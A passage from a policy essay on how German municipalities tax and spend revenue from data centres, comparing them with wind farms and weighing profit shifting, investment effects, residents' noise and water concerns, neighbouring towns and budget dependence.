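A data centre, like a wind turbine, stays where it is built, but an international group can shift the profit elsewhere through the prices its subsidiaries charge each other. *Fiscal Consequences of Corporate Tax Avoidance* (2026) finds that business tax revenue fell after a rate increase in municipalities with many subsidiaries of multinationals that avoid tax aggressively. A council that raises its rate after attracting a cloud company, as it might with a wind farm, may therefore collect less revenue.

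Raising the local tax rate can also send later investment elsewhere. Meyer and Wulff, in *The impact of corporate taxes on (renewable) power generation capacity*, compared German municipalities in the same district. An increase of one standard deviation in the local tax rate was associated with 3 percent less renewable and 11 percent less non-renewable generating capacity. There was no such reduction for state-owned and tax-exempt plants, which is evidence that the tax was the cause. Operators often build data centres in stages, so a town that raises its rate after the first hall is built may not get the second.

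The safest course for a host town is to set a moderate business tax multiplier and keep it unchanged for several years. The town gives up some revenue, but it protects local firms and stays attractive for a data centre extension.

### Objections to paying the municipality

Opponents can object that the tax goes into the general budget rather than to people living beside the data centre. If the town uses it to repay a loan, residents who hear the generators being tested do not notice the benefit. The consultancy adelphi's *Germany's policy practices for improving community acceptance of wind farms* recommends reserving the tax from wind farms for investments that residents can see. Hünfelden's swimming pool shows how a mayor can make this argument. The argument works best if the council names the project before the vote, but the project needs to be one it can postpone, because the tax may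 arrive years later or not at all.

Even a visible investment may not compensate the residents who lose most from a data centre. A new sports hall benefits the whole town, but if data centres lower nearby house prices as wind turbines do, the loss falls on a few streets. The council could spend part of the money on those streets, for example on noise barriers, trees or cheap heat from the data centre. How the council divides the tax revenue matters more to these residents than the size of the municipality's share.

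A second difficulty is that money does not make a data centre quieter or reduce its demand for water and electricity. This is most obvious in Brandenburg, where opponents worry about scarce water. The Green parliamentary group argues in *Nachhaltige europäische Rechenzentren* (Grüne im Bundestag, 2026) that operators should not build in areas short of water unless they use closed cooling systems that need no continuous supply. It also calls for independent reports on how data centres affect regional water supplies, and expects environmental assessments to improve acceptance. Lübcke's party colleagues in Brandenburg suggest using the payment per megawatt to protect local water resources or use waste heat.

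Tax revenue can pay for a heat network but cannot restore depleted groundwater. Water use and noise are better settled in the planning contract. A larger tax share could weaken that contract, because a council that expects 7 million euros a year may accept louder cooling equipment to avoid losing the project. Residents would then have more reason to object. To avoid this, the council could publish its conditions on noise and water before it discusses the tax.

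Neighbouring municipalities may also be affected by a data centre without receiving a share of its business tax. A data centre on the edge of one village can stand closer to the houses of the next, but the tax is divided along municipal boundaries. Brandenburg has addressed this problem for wind farms by requiring operators to pay 10,000 euros a year for each new turbine to the municipalities within three kilometres, as Clean Energy Wire reports. The short distance seems sensible, since Germeshausen and colleagues found that the effect on searches for green electricity more than halved between three and five kilometres from a turbine.

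The Brandenburg Greens cite the wind levy as a model for their payment per megawatt, but they would give all the money to the host municipality. Sharing it with municipalities within a few kilometres would reach more of the people who see and hear the buildings. It would do less for people affected by pressure on water supplies or grid capacity, which can extend over a much larger area. Under the federal tax rule, neighbouring municipalities benefit only indirectly, through the levy the host pays to its county.

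Finally, the host municipality would depend heavily on one taxpayer, whose profit it cannot influence. Spanish municipalities spent their income from wind farms on both investment and running costs, according to Serra-Sala. Using such income for running costs is riskier, because a town can delay a new road but has to pay its nursery staff every month.

A council that needs a data centre's tax to balance its budget will also find it harder to refuse later planning requests from the operator, such as one for a second hall. The town can limit this dependence by spending the tax on one-off projects and keeping a reserve.
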